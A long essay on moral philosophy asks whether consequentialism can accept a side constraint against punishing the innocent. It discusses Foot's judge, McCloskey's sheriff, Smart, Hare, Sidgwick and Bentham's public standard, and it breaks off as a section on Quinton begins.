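# Can consequentialism accept a side constraint against punishing the innocent?

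## The case of the innocent scapegoat and what the dispute is about

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories on which the rightness of what people do depends, directly or indirectly, only on how good the results are. Utilitarianism, the best-known of these theories, judges results only by well-being. Consequentialists defend criminal punishment on the grounds that it deters, restrains or reforms people who would otherwise do harm, and this good has to outweigh the suffering that punishment causes. A standard objection is that if only results count, an official ought to punish a person he knows to be innocent whenever that would do enough good, and most people are sure that this would be wrong.

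*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Philippa Foot, 1967) contains a much-quoted version of the case. Rioters demand that a judge find the culprit for a crime, and threaten bloody revenge on one section of the community if he does not. Nobody knows who did it, and the judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot then gave the mob five hostages so that the numbers would match those of another case. In that case, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track with five workmen to a track with one. In both cases, the choice is between one death and five. Yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one, while most of them are appalled at the thought of framing the innocent man.

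The corruption of the courts explains only part of this difference, because Foot was also horrified by the imagined case of a private person who kills someone and passes him off as the criminal. Uncertainty about the outcome is another real difference. The man on the track might cling to the side of the tunnel and survive, whereas the judge needs his victim dead and must find another way if the hanging fails. A consequentialist can use this difference, but Foot put it aside because in some cases both deaths are certain. She argued instead that people owe one another non-interference more strictly than help. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few as he can, but the judge would be injuring someone in order to help others.

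Foot was writing about abortion and intention, and consequentialism was not her main target. But her two cases are awkward for anyone who judges acts by their results, because the results are nearly the same. Byas, in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob*, calls her statement of the case representative and gives three reasons why executing the man seems perverse. It uses him as a mere means to other people's safety. It lets the rioters' bloodlust determine what morality requires. And it uses the criminal law, which exists to respond to murder, to commit murder.

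The charge is older than Foot's judge. E. F. Carritt made it in 1947, in a passage that Rawls quoted at length in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). If some very cruel crime became common and the police caught none of the criminals, Carritt argued, it might be highly expedient to hang an innocent man as an example, provided that everybody believed him guilty. He conceded that this would prevent slightly less crime than hanging a real felon, since the innocent man would probably not have gone on to commit such crimes. H. J. McCloskey's example of 1957 is closer to Foot's. His sheriff can prevent deadly race riots only by framing a Black man for a rape the sheriff knows he did not commit. Carritt's hanging does good by frightening would-be criminals, so its benefit depends on what in fact deters them. McCloskey's sheriff and Foot's judge are placating a mob, so evidence about the deterrence of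 ordinary crime has little bearing on their cases.

Elizabeth Anscombe, who coined the term "consequentialism" in 1958, refused to debate whether punishing the innocent could be justified. She held that having a man judicially punished for what he clearly had not done was a paradigm of injustice, whatever results were expected. She did not want to argue with anyone who thought, in advance, that such an act might be open for consideration, because he showed "a corrupt mind", but she regarded someone who wavered when actually facing the choice as merely a normally tempted human being. In discussion, somebody proposed a case in which a government must execute an innocent man or face a war with hydrogen bombs. She objected that such examples allow only compliance or open defiance, when a real government might pretend to be willing and arrange for the man to escape. Her refusal may well describe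 how a just person thinks, but it gives someone who already doubts the prohibition no reason to accept it, and philosophers have continued to debate the question.

### The argument step by step

Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Problem of Punishing the Innocent* (2011), a blog post on utilitarian theories of punishment, sets the objection out in numbered premises. In a form that covers consequentialism generally, it runs like this:

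1. If consequentialism is true, punishing someone is right whenever no available alternative has better results.
2. In some possible cases, punishing a person whom the punisher knows to be innocent has better results than any alternative.
3. So, if consequentialism is true, punishing an innocent person is right in those cases.
4. Punishing an innocent person is not right in those cases.
5. So consequentialism is false.

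The steps follow, which leaves a consequentialist to deny premise 1, 2 or 4.

Premise 1 is true of act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better results. It is not true of rule consequentialism, which says that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. A code that lets judges frame people might be a terrible code even if one particular framing would save lives. Rawls also rejected the premise. He applied the utilitarian test to the institution of punishment rather than to individual verdicts, and he doubted that an institution with the power to condemn the innocent, which he called telishment, could ever pass. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, replied that rule utilitarianism does no better than act utilitarianism, because both lead to unjust punishments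 when applied consistently.

Some defenders attack premise 2 on the facts. As Byas reports, Kai Nielsen argued that word of the framing would get out, after which nobody would trust verdicts and mobs would learn that threats work. But the premise concerns possible cases, so a critic can stipulate that the framing stays secret. Other defenders revise what counts as a good or bad result. They may count the unjust punishment itself as a grave evil. Or they may rank outcomes differently for different agents, so that for the judge, though perhaps for nobody else, his own framing of an innocent man is worse than the killings he could have prevented.

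That leaves premise 4, the moral judgment itself. J. J. C. Smart, in his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), a debate with Bernard Williams, pointed out that any ethics of duties that ignores consequences must in some possible cases require avoidable misery. If condemning the judge means accepting that misery, an act consequentialist may prefer to defend him. Philosophical Disquisitions cites Howard Simmons for the related thought that people who fully took in the sheriff case's assumptions might become less confident in their judgment. The post also questions whether a moral theory has to give acceptable answers in every possible world, and adds that if wildly improbable cases can refute a theory, they can also unsettle an intuition.

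Some philosophers accept the whole argument but still think the institution of punishment has a consequentialist purpose. They hold a mixed theory, in which a principle of justice limits who may be punished.

### What it would be to accept a side constraint

The term "side constraint" comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which contrasts constraints with goals and illustrates the difference with the scapegoat and the mob. Suppose a corrupt prosecutor is about to get five innocent people convicted, and a judge can stop him only by having one other innocent person convicted. If the judge's goal is to minimize the number of innocent people punished, he should have the one convicted. A side constraint forbids this, because it limits what he himself may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of having others break the same constraint less often.

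So a consequentialist does not get a side constraint just by caring a lot about injustice. However heavily he weighs each unjust punishment, five of them weigh more than one, as long as the scale is the same for everybody. Rawls had come close to Nozick's idea almost twenty years earlier, when he described what retributivists (who think that punishment must fit what people deserve) wanted to add to utilitarianism. They wanted to maximize the general good, but "subject to the constraint that no one's rights may be violated". Rawls thought that the classical utilitarians had proposed something like this more complicated view, though he did not argue for this.

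"Accepting" such a limit can also mean three different things, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from this ambiguity. A person may accept it in actual cases, agreeing that officials who frame innocent people act wrongly. He may treat it as binding when he decides, so that as a judge he would not consider the benefits of a false conviction at all. Or he may hold that breaking it would be wrong in any possible case, whatever the results.

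An act consequentialist can accept much of this. He can believe that framing people never in fact has the best results, and he can want judges who would never consider calculating the consequences, because judges who calculate make mistakes and abuse their power. Here he relies on the distinction between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes acts right, and a decision procedure, the method people should use to decide. But he cannot call the framing wrong in a case where, by stipulation, it has the best results.

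Many critics of consequentialism do not themselves accept a constraint without exceptions. Nozick left open whether constraints give way in order to avert a catastrophe. W. D. Ross, who pressed the charge against utilitarians in 1930, did not rule out that the national interest could outweigh the wrong of condemning an innocent man. For that reason, Anscombe saw no important difference between him and the utilitarians he criticised. It would therefore be odd to fault consequentialists merely for not accepting an exceptionless constraint. The sharper objection is to their explanation of why the constraint holds when it does.

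The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised March 2026) turns this complaint into a dilemma. If a ban on punishing the innocent rests on the good it does, it is contingent, because it protects innocent people only as long as doing so serves the system's aims. If the ban is more than contingent, it seems to rest on a non-consequentialist principle, which makes the theory mixed rather than purely consequentialist. Critics use the first half of the dilemma against quite different replies. They say that a judge who treats framing an innocent person as unthinkable because that policy works best still misses the intrinsic wrong done to the victim, and they say much the same of theories that give the criminal law a richer set of aims.

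If a limit on punishing the innocent depends on results, how serious a problem that is depends on the kind of dependence. A limit that gives way whenever a particular verdict would do more good is not worth having. But a limit might hold regardless of the results of any single verdict, and depend on results only in that people would have had reason to adopt a different rule if human beings or courts had been very different. Rule consequentialists accept this second kind of dependence and can reasonably ask why it is a problem. Their critics answer that the wrong in hanging the scapegoat concerns the scapegoat himself, and that hanging him would be wrong under any code.

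The other half of the dilemma is less secure than it looks, because it is not obvious which theories count as consequentialist. A theory on which each agent should rank his own injustices as especially bad outcomes can support a limit on punishing the innocent that does not depend on further effects. Whether that theory is still consequentialist depends partly on how the word is defined.

### Where the charge came from

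In *Classical Utilitarianism from Hume to Mill*, Rosen (2003) argues that this objection, natural as it seems, was not made in the eighteenth century, when Jeremy Bentham was working out his theory of punishment. He traces it to the British Idealists, the Hegel-influenced philosophers of the late nineteenth century. His account revises his earlier article, *Utilitarianism and the Punishment of the Innocent* (1997). F. H. Bradley remarked in 1876 that, for all utilitarians could show, ninety-nine men might rightly hang a hundredth if they found it convenient. Bradley did not develop the remark, and Rosen finds nothing like it in T. H. Green, Bernard Bosanquet or J. M. E. McTaggart.

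Rosen thinks the Idealists did contribute a new notion of deterrence. They separated it from Bentham's wider accounting of pleasures and pains and paired it with retribution, which ties punishment to an offence already committed. Deterrence alone would license punishing anybody, guilty or not, so it seemed to need some retribution to make it morally acceptable. A. C. Ewing gave this picture its lasting form in *The Morality of Punishment* (1929). Ross, who wrote the foreword to Ewing's book, stated the charge explicitly a year later. McCloskey cited Ross, Smart answered McCloskey, and by then the innocent scapegoat had become a standard problem.

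Rosen argues that the picture gets Bentham wrong in two ways. First, Bentham expected punishment not only to deter crime but also to reform offenders and satisfy the community. Second, he didn't derive each sentence directly from the principle of utility. He relied on secondary principles, which he justified by utility, such as the principle that punishment should be in proportion to the harm done by the crime. Where there is no harm, there is no crime and so nothing to punish.

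Other evidence supports this. Rosen quotes William Paley, a utilitarian who in 1785 wanted fewer guilty people to escape but insisted that no purpose of punishment could require knowingly sacrificing even "the meanest subject". Rosen also notes that Kant worried that utilitarians would let the guilty off, not that they would punish the innocent. In a note to *The Permissibility of Deterrence*, Steven Sverdlik reports that he too found no trace of the objection in Kant when he searched through the history. Binder and Smith observe in *Framed* (2000) that the critics cite no text in which the founders of utilitarian penology endorse framing anyone. They go further than Rosen and read Bentham's utility as a standard for public deliberation, which officials cannot meet by deceiving the public.

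This is a strong defence of Bentham but a weaker one of utilitarianism, because the critics' claim, as Binder and Smith recognise, was always about what the theory implies, not what its founders wrote. Rosen himself says only that the principle of proportion would "generally" exclude punishing the innocent. The contingency problem remains, because if utility justifies the principle, we can still ask what should happen when following it does more harm than good.

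William Godwin is an awkward exception to this history. He drew the conclusion in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* in 1793, more than eighty years before Bradley. He believed that people cannot help what they do, that strictly speaking nobody deserves anything, and that inflicting suffering is right wherever it clearly produces an overbalance of good. An innocent man was therefore "the proper subject of it, if it tend to good", and a guilty man was a proper subject only on the same condition. Rosen's introduction lists Godwin among the writers whom the book virtually ignores. One might exclude him from the utilitarian tradition because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin*, his idea of utility is so bound up with truth and wisdom that his position looks more like perfectionism, the view that what matters is the development of human excellence. But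 he did judge punishment purely by the good it would do, and he openly accepted the conclusion that later critics would offer as a refutation.

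## Act consequentialism: no limit on what is right, a firm rule for judges

Godwin wrote as if the conclusion did not trouble him. J. J. C. Smart, the best-known act consequentialist to accept it since, disliked it. McCloskey had remarked that, as far as he knew, Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian who was "happy" to say that the sheriff should frame the innocent man. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Smart mildly objected to the word, writing that even in his most utilitarian moods he was not happy about the conclusion. But he agreed that McCloskey could always change the story until a consistent utilitarian had to agree that the sheriff should frame the man, for instance by giving the sheriff first-rate evidence that nobody would find out.

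Smart did not want sheriffs in office who would punish an innocent person, though. He thought that a man tough enough to do it would be dangerous, and that a utilitarian might well prefer to live among people too squeamish for it. Many act consequentialists defend some version of the view that punishing an innocent person is not wrong in every possible case, but that judges should still treat it as out of the question. These claims are consistent because the first is about what makes an act right and the second is about how judges should make decisions. It is harder to say whether a thoughtful judge could believe both and still behave well.

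### Accepting the verdict

When Smart published the first edition of his essay in 1961, he was inclined to respond to clashes between utilitarianism and ordinary moral feeling by saying "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness". He reasoned that if the purpose of morality is to serve the general happiness, a feeling that works against that purpose has no authority and probably comes from childhood training. By 1973 he saw a weakness in this argument, since approval of general benevolence may come from childhood training too. He now sometimes judged his particular feelings by the general principle and sometimes judged the principle by his feelings, and suspected that no ethical theory could satisfy both tendencies. He still accepted the utilitarian verdict in the sheriff case because the alternative, large-scale avoidable misery, seemed no more palatable.

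Smart also doubted Ross's compromise, on which people weigh injustice against misery case by case. He asked how anyone can balance a serious injustice against hundreds of painful deaths. The question is fair, but it doesn't obviously favour utilitarians. They avoid the difficulty by giving the injustice no weight of its own, and whether it has any is the point in dispute.

Kai Nielsen defended direct consequentialism against the same charge in *Against moral conservativism* (1972), where Byas finds two replies. The first is the factual claim that a framing would damage the courts' credibility, teach mobs that threats work, and embolden less scrupulous judges to give false verdicts. The second, for cases where the facts don't support the first, compares the consequentialist verdict with the rival principle that nobody may punish the innocent whatever the consequences. Byas illustrates the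 comparison with a choice between punishing one innocent person and allowing the destruction of the universe, where it is hard to argue for allowing the destruction.

That is a good argument against an absolute prohibition, but Foot's judge has only five lives to save. Someone can agree that a judge may punish an innocent person to save the universe and still think that five lives are far too few to justify it. A consequentialist will ask what makes the difference, if not the amount of harm, and at what point between five lives and the universe the answer changes. His opponent may reply that he cannot say exactly where, just as he cannot say exactly how inconvenient a promise must become before he may break it.

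Mirko Bagaric and Kumar Amarasekara (2000) criticised four retributivist theories and called for a return to a simple utilitarian one, according to Duff's *In Defence of One Type of Retributivism*. They accepted that utilitarianism might require punishing an innocent person in an extreme situation, but argued that this is no worse than things most people already approve of. In wartime, governments order healthy young men to fight, sometimes against hopeless odds, and threaten them with prison or death if they refuse. The conscripts have done nothing wrong, and nobody listens when they protest that they have rights. Smart had drawn a similar comparison with a battalion commander who sacrifices a patrol to save a company. Bagaric and Amarasekara conceded that what people do cannot settle what they ought to do. But the scapegoat objection relies on people's horror at utilitarianism's verdict,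 and both thought this horror should count for less if the same people calmly accept conscription.

They also used the story that Churchill let the Germans bomb Coventry to avoid revealing that Britain had broken their codes. Historians have mostly rejected that story, and even if it were true, Churchill would have failed to warn people rather than had them killed. Conscription is the better example because the state imposes the risk of death on innocent people for the sake of others. Still, the army does not lie about the conscript. It picks him by published rules, tells him why it needs him, and puts his name on a memorial if he dies, whereas the scapegoat dies with everybody believing that he was a rapist or a murderer. If that difference matters a great deal, a person can consistently accept conscription and reject framing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the critics' general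 answer to Smart and to Bagaric and Amarasekara, that we cannot put aside the moral significance of injustice in this way.

### Whether far-fetched cases count as evidence

In 1965 the journal *Inquiry* published McCloskey's attack on utilitarian theories of punishment, followed directly by a reply. McCloskey again tested utilitarianism by asking whether "the common moral consciousness" could accept the punishments the theory called for. He held that which punishments are just is a separate question from which are useful, and that we have to answer the question of justice before we can know which punishments are permissible.

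Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, rejected the test. He argued that McCloskey's examples were often fanciful and that this greatly weakened them, though McCloskey denied it. He also thought some conflict with common opinion was a good sign, because a theory that never conflicted with it could not be used to criticise it. He agreed with McCloskey that retreating to rule utilitarianism was absurd, and defended act utilitarianism without modification. He maintained that utilitarians can make more room for the sentiments McCloskey appealed to than McCloskey realised.

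Act consequentialism is a claim about what makes acts right in every possible case, so a fanciful case seems to test it as well as any other. Smart took this view. He hoped that McCloskey's case would remain a mere logical possibility, but did not offer its improbability as an answer. The objection that an example is fanciful should therefore be about our reactions to it. People learned to be horrified by framing in a world where officials who frame people do enormous harm, and they may be unable to suppress that horror when asked to imagine that no harm will follow.

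The consequentialist philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell writes in his blog post *Objections to Consequentialism* (2014) that the usual counterexamples describe an act that seems reckless, and that merely stipulating that the act "really is" for the best does not undo our aversion to such recklessness. He makes an exception for cases of sadistic mobs, which he thinks show a fault in hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain count. That exception would cover a crowd whose enjoyment of the hanging outweighs the victim's pain, but not Foot's judge, who wants to save five lives, since lives count on almost any view of what is good.

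This diagnosis has some merit, but people seem able to accept stipulations when Foot tells them about the tram. They accept that the workman on the side track will certainly die and that nothing else will go wrong, and they steer towards him. Chappell could answer that steering a tram away from five people is not the kind of act that usually ends in disaster, so people have less aversion to set aside. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing with evidence that people's verdicts on the judge soften as they come to believe the stipulations. One of Chappell's readers described what would count against the diagnosis, namely people who really believe that an act does the most good and still judge it wrong.

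Eduardo Rivera-López tried to construct a counterexample that would meet this standard. As Chappell explains in *Counterexamples to Consequentialism* (2012), Rivera-López required that the story keep the causal connections we would normally expect and that the act not undermine institutions that consequentialists approve of. He started from very inconclusive research suggesting that each execution deters enough murders to save 18 lives. If this were true and well known, a man in Oklahoma could murder someone in an especially heinous way, expect the state to execute him for it, and save more lives than he took, without secrecy or a corrupt trial.

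Chappell found it hard to believe that executions could do so much good, and he thought that anyone devoted enough to consider the plan would have better ways of helping. But he accepted that the murder could be worthwhile in the case as stipulated. He added that a man who preferred doing good by murder to doing as much good by charity would show malice, and might deserve more blame than an ordinary person who did less good. The reply is consistent, and it shows that Chappell does not rely only on his complaint about recklessness. When a critic supplies an example without recklessness, he accepts the verdict, as Smart did.

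### What the verdict turns on

A simple calculation shows how an act consequentialist would approach a case with ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 0.5 chance of a riot that would kill 10 people. If he refuses to frame anybody, he should expect 0.5 × 10 = 5 deaths. Framing an innocent man would prevent the riot but cause 1 certain death. If the public found out, however, further violence and a collapse of trust in the courts would together cause 30 deaths.

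If the chance of exposure is 0.2, framing the man leads to an expected 1 + (0.2 × 30) = 7 deaths, more than the 5 expected from the riot. If the chance is 0.1, the expected number is 1 + (0.1 × 30) = 4, fewer than 5. The two options are equal when the chance of exposure is 4 in 30, or about 0.13. If lives are all that counts, a 0.5 chance of ten deaths outweighs one certain death, so it does not settle the matter that the man's death is certain and the riot is not. Smart rejected an objection to the sheriff that relied on that difference.

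Other facts would change the result just as easily. If framing somebody would stop the riot only four times out of five, the 0.2 chance that the riot happens anyway adds one expected death. With a 0.1 chance of exposure, framing and refusing then each lead to 5 expected deaths. Smart thought that tyrants who commit atrocities for the sake of Utopia go wrong on such matters, because they mistake probabilities for certainties and overlook how atrocities brutalise the people who order them and carry them out.

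Critics can object that the man is just as innocent when the chance of exposure is 0.1 as when it is 0.2, yet under act consequentialism the judge should have him hanged in the first case and not in the second. An act consequentialist has to accept this, and can only reply that most grave decisions depend on facts of this sort.

The calculation is also about what the judge should expect, while the act consequentialist criterion, as usually stated in this debate, is about what would really happen. As Williams notes in his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against*, an agent may be blamelessly ignorant of which act is right. If the judge takes the 0.1 risk and the truth comes out, 31 people die and he has acted wrongly, even if his estimate was reasonable. If he refuses and the crowd goes home, he has acted rightly by luck. Some consequentialists avoid this result by making rightness depend on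 expected value instead, but the man's innocence isn't decisive on either version.

One could also ask a different question about the figure of 30 deaths, which one of Chappell's readers raised about a surgeon who secretly kills a healthy person to give his organs to five patients. Chappell had counted the loss of trust in hospitals among the bad results of the killing. The reader replied that people trust hospitals partly because they believe doctors must never do this, and asked what right a consequentialist has to value trust that rests on a belief he thinks false. Shouldn't he hope that more rational institutions replace such hospitals? Chappell answered that people would stay away from hospitals and die, and that consequentialists want people to be well off whether or not those people endorse consequentialism.

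The same answer applies to courts. If witnesses stop coming forward and suspects shoot at the police because nobody believes in fair trials any more, the deaths count whatever beliefs caused them. But people are outraged at a framing partly because they believe it is a terrible injustice, and as the act consequentialist persuades more of them, less of that outrage remains to deter the next judge. The act consequentialist can still appeal to their fear, since anyone might be the next scapegoat.

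### A rule for people who make mistakes

No actual judge would know whether the chance of exposure was 0.1 or 0.2. He would have a crowd outside, a few hours to decide, and strong personal reasons for wanting the crisis to end. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher and utilitarian, built his moral theory around this kind of limitation. He presented it in *Moral Conflicts* (Hare 1978), a lecture about situations where our duties seem to clash, and at length in his book *Moral Thinking* (1981).

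Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that they learned while growing up, and feel guilt or indignation when somebody breaks them. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Hare's book in the London Review of Books, describes these as rough principles for people who must act with little time to think and imperfect knowledge of the facts. At the critical level, people set their intuitions aside and ask which principles it would be best to have. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no weaknesses, who could think critically all the time and would always do what an act utilitarian should. Human beings think critically when they have the leisure for it, mostly to choose the principles that they will then follow without calculating. Hare complained that other philosophers treated their intuitions as the foundation of morality,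 when the intuitions themselves needed justifying.

On this view of punishment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, useful punishments of innocent people are extremely unlikely and officials could not reliably identify them, so officials will do best if they think and act as though such punishments were intrinsically wrong.

A firm rule against framing saves more lives than letting officials decide only if officials are wrong often enough. Suppose that a framing that is for the best saves 10 more lives than refusing would, and that a mistaken one loses 2 more. If officials are right in a proportion *p* of the cases where they decide to frame somebody, allowing them to do it saves 10*p* lives and loses 2(1 − *p*) per decision, on average. Allowing it therefore saves lives overall only if 10*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), which means that *p* must be more than one in six.

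The one-in-six threshold may sound low enough to support giving judges this power, but even accurate officials could fall far short of it, because *p* is the share of actual framings that would be justified, not the share of cases that officials assess correctly. Suppose that framing someone would be for the best in 100 of 100,000 tense cases, and that officials assess any case correctly 95 times out of 100. They will recognise 95 of the 100, but they will also misjudge 5 per cent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 cases. Only 95 of their 5,090 framings would be justified, or about one in 54. The policy would save 950 lives and lose 9,990. To reach the one-in-six threshold, officials would have to misjudge fewer than about one in 200 of the cases where framing would not be for the best.

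The losses may also be larger than the example assumes. If a mistaken framing led to 30 deaths, officials would need to be right three times out of four. The power to frame people does harm even when nobody uses it, because it gives mobs more reason to make threats and defendants less reason to trust their trials. All these figures are invented, and a critic could choose others. The conclusion that officials should follow a rule without exceptions is a factual claim that could turn out false, but it is plausible because the people who would make the exceptions are under pressure and often have something to gain.

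Hare's account has a gap here. He sent people to the critical level when their intuitive principles conflict, and the sheriff's principles do conflict, because he has a duty to protect the town as well as a duty not to convict the innocent. So it seems the sheriff should calculate after all. Hare could reply that critical thinkers can settle some conflicts in advance, when they are calm. They can adopt the principle that a court's duty not to convict falsely never yields to the duty to keep the peace, and train judges to follow it. Hare did hold that people facing real risk and uncertainty should normally decide at the intuitive level. But "normally" allows exceptions, and his critics are asking about an exceptional case.

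A century earlier, Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, distinguished exceptions that a utilitarian would want everybody in the same position to make from exceptions that he wants to make alone. Someone who lies about how he voted in a secret ballot, and thinks that everyone may do so, has only replaced a simple rule about truthfulness with a more complicated one. A judge who frames an innocent person could hardly say that every judge in his position may do the same, because if they all did, mobs would soon learn to create the same situation. He has to claim that his act does good as long as few others imitate it.

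Sidgwick took such claims seriously. An army marching over a bridge may break it, but a single traveller does no harm by crossing. Common sense allows people to remain celibate, although universal celibacy would be a disaster, because everyone knows that most people want to marry. They still want to when they know that celibacy is permissible. Sidgwick thought moral convictions were different. If people generally accepted that anyone might lie when he liked, the feeling against lying, which keeps most people truthful, would decay. A judge who frames an innocent person relies on other people's conviction that framing is wrong while exempting himself from it. Sidgwick allowed that such an exemption could sometimes be justified in society as it was, but he thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that he was not doing harm on the whole.

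### Bentham's public standard

Sidgwick and Hare both asked what an individual who accepts utilitarianism should do. Binder and Smith argue that Bentham did not intend utility to answer that question. He assumed that private people mostly pursue their own interests, and he thought individuals were not competent to work out the public welfare by themselves. He offered utility as a standard for public acts such as legislation, where people can openly dispute each other's estimates of the consequences. The public therefore has no reason to rely on an official's private opinion that some measure would do good unless that opinion has certain institutions behind it.

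One of these requirements is legality, under which a legislature publishes formal rules and judges apply them faithfully with very little discretion. Another is accountability, which makes legislators answer to the public they represent. A third is publicity, which opens all government decisions to scrutiny, along with the information and reasons behind them. Foot's judge violates all three. He convicts a man in defiance of the rules, based on an estimate he made alone, and his plan works only if nobody ever learns his reasons. On Binder and Smith's reading, his decision does not meet the conditions for applying Bentham's standard, so the shocking result does not come from that standard. Asking the legislature for permission would not solve the problem either because, as Binder and Smith note, other defenders of utilitarianism had already shown that an openly announced policy of punishing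 the innocent is unlikely to be useful.

This gives a better reason for ignoring the judge's calculation than the possibility that he made a mistake. Even if his estimate is correct, nobody else has been able to test it, and the people who would bear the risk had no say. Binder and Smith still call the doctrine consequentialist, because the institutions exist to give the public reliable knowledge about consequences.

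A modern act consequentialist can accept much of this, but not the conclusion that framing is excluded from the start. He believes an act is right because of how good its results are, whether or not anyone can check them. He values publicity because it usually leads to better decisions, but in the stipulated case it would lead to a massacre. On Binder and Smith's interpretation, Bentham avoids the implication that framing could be right because he did not derive his theory of punishment from any general ethical theory. He therefore has an answer for anyone designing a legal system, but he never meant his principle to settle whether the judge in Foot's story would act wrongly, all things considered.

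### A limit that depends on results

The complaint that a limit based on results is merely contingent has much less force against the two-level view's rule for officials than against its criterion of rightness. The rule rests on broad facts, for example that judges make mistakes, secrets get out, and a crowd that has got its way once will try again. These facts change slowly if at all, and a judge who has absorbed the rule will not reconsider it in each new crisis. The criterion of rightness is less stable because it applies to each act separately. A judge who obeys the rule in the exceptional case where breaking it would have better results therefore acts wrongly, although an act consequentialist may praise his character and be glad that he holds office.

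In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams warned that theories which rely too freely on indirect reasoning lose their utilitarian rationale and become "vanishingly forms of utilitarianism at all". If everyone should always think like a believer in absolute rights, it is unclear what use anyone has for the belief that results are what count. A defender can reply that people can use it when they design institutions, because they then have time to think about results, and when they face conflicts that the accepted rules do not cover. He might also say that a criterion of rightness can be true without being much use in a crisis.

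Williams also argued that we should ask whether we "really accept utilitarianism's way of looking at the question" before asking whether we agree with its answer. An act consequentialist asked why the judge should not frame the man will mention unreliable estimates, copycat mobs and the danger of exposure. He will also count the man's death as a serious harm. But he would count a guilty man's suffering in the same way, so the man's innocence matters to him only through its effects, whereas most people would give it as their first reason.

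### The official who is sure

The problem is harder if a judge who knows all this becomes convinced that he is facing a real exception. The reason for the rule was that officials make mistakes. If he is sure he is not making one, that reason no longer seems to apply, and he has nothing left to weigh against the lives he could save. Smart can hardly tell him to follow the rule anyway, because Smart criticized rule utilitarians for doing that and called it "rule worship".

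The judge should assess his own certainty along with the other facts. In the example with 100,000 cases, officials framed somebody only when they had concluded that it was for the best, and they were wrong about 53 times out of 54. If he has no special reason to think his judgment is better than theirs, he too has about one chance in 54 of being right, even if he feels sure. This gives him a consequentialist reason to refuse in this particular case, so he does not have to follow a rule that he believes will do harm. The reason fails only if he has evidence that the other officials lacked.

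In *Counterexamples to Consequentialism*, Chappell says that an agent who commits a typically disastrous act and happens to get away with it was almost certainly not warranted in expecting to, and that consequentialists can condemn him as reckless. It would be different if the voice of God had assured the agent that nobody would ever find out. Chappell therefore distinguishes between harvesting organs from innocent people in ordinary circumstances, the kind of case that formed people's moral reactions, and doing so with "100% reliable testimony" that it will save the most innocent lives and have no unintended long-run effects. With such testimony he endorses the killing, though he grants that it remains a bitter pill to swallow. He says it helps to imagine vividly the five people who would otherwise die, and to guard against favouring the status quo.

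So a judge who is sure on ordinary evidence should distrust himself, but one who has infallible testimony should frame the man. No judge has ever had infallible testimony, so the concession matters little in practice. The right answer is less clear when the evidence is better than a hunch but still fallible. In Smart's telling, McCloskey's sheriff has first-rate empirical evidence that nobody will find him out. If the chance of exposure in the earlier calculation is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the expected number of deaths from framing falls to 1.3, against 5 for refusing. A consequentialist can insist that real officials never have such evidence, and he is probably right about nearly all of them.

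Smart's remarks on squeamishness suggest another way to stop the sheriff. People who cannot bring themselves to frame anyone will not do it even when they are certain it would be for the best, and a community that remembers how selfish people can be has good reason to want such officials. This seems sound as advice on appointing judges, but it gives a particular judge no reason to refuse. He may agree that the inhibition is good to have and still see it tonight as a weakness that will lead to five deaths. If he refuses, it will be because he cannot do otherwise, and if he overcomes the inhibition, the theory gives no ground for saying that he acted wrongly.

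### Keeping the exception secret

If framing an innocent person does good only while the public does not know about it, the judge must also hide it for it to be right. Sidgwick openly accepted this implication. He thought it conceivable that an act would be right if the agent could keep it fairly quiet and wrong if he did it openly. He also thought it might be best for one person to do an act and for everyone else to blame him for it. Sidgwick knew that ordinary people reject esoteric morality, meaning a morality that differs from the one people are openly taught. He thought there were good utilitarian reasons for them to go on rejecting it, because a general belief that secrecy can excuse an act would encourage wrongdoers to hide. He concluded that the view that secrecy can make an act right should be kept comparatively secret.

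Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. The name evokes an elite that runs a society by a theory it does not trust the natives to know. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend Sidgwick, list Kant, Rawls, Bernard Gert, Brad Hooker and T. M. Scanlon among the philosophers whose idea of morality conflicts with Sidgwick's. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) accept that consequentialism does seem to imply that it is sometimes right to do secretly what it would not be right to do openly or to recommend in public. They think that admitting this helps to explain how someone can have reason to accept consequentialism while disapproving of some of its implications. On a two-level view, consequentialism may itself recommend that people feel this disapproval.

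Part of the position can be made public. A government could announce that no official may ever frame anyone, and give as its reason that no official can be trusted to know when it would do good. Hare and Smart both published their theories, and there is no sign that officials have acted on them. But nobody could announce an actual exception to the rule, or a course that taught judges to recognise one.

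The colonial comparison seems especially apt for courts, because a verdict is a public statement, presented with evidence, that a person did something, and a judge who frames someone issues a false one to people who cannot correct it. On Binder and Smith's account, Bentham required publicity to prevent officials from doing this. Sidgwick regarded the secrecy as a makeshift for imperfect societies. He wrote that such perplexities would vanish in a community of enlightened utilitarians, because nobody there could expect other people to act on different moral principles from his own. A judge in that community could not count on the public to go on believing that framing is always wrong, but he would presumably not face a lynch mob either.

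## Justifying the practice and justifying the verdict: Quinton, Rawls and Hart

Anthony Quinton, a British philosopher, argued in 1954 that "punishing the innocent" is a contradiction in terms, because "punishment" means suffering imposed for breaking the law. On his view, a judge who frames an innocent man can only pretend to punish him. Hanging the man may be murder, but it is not punishment. Quinton thought that retributivists had been right about what the word means, and that this left utilitarians free to explain why punishment is worth having. If so, nobody can accuse a utilitarian who justifies punishment of also justifying punishment of the innocent.

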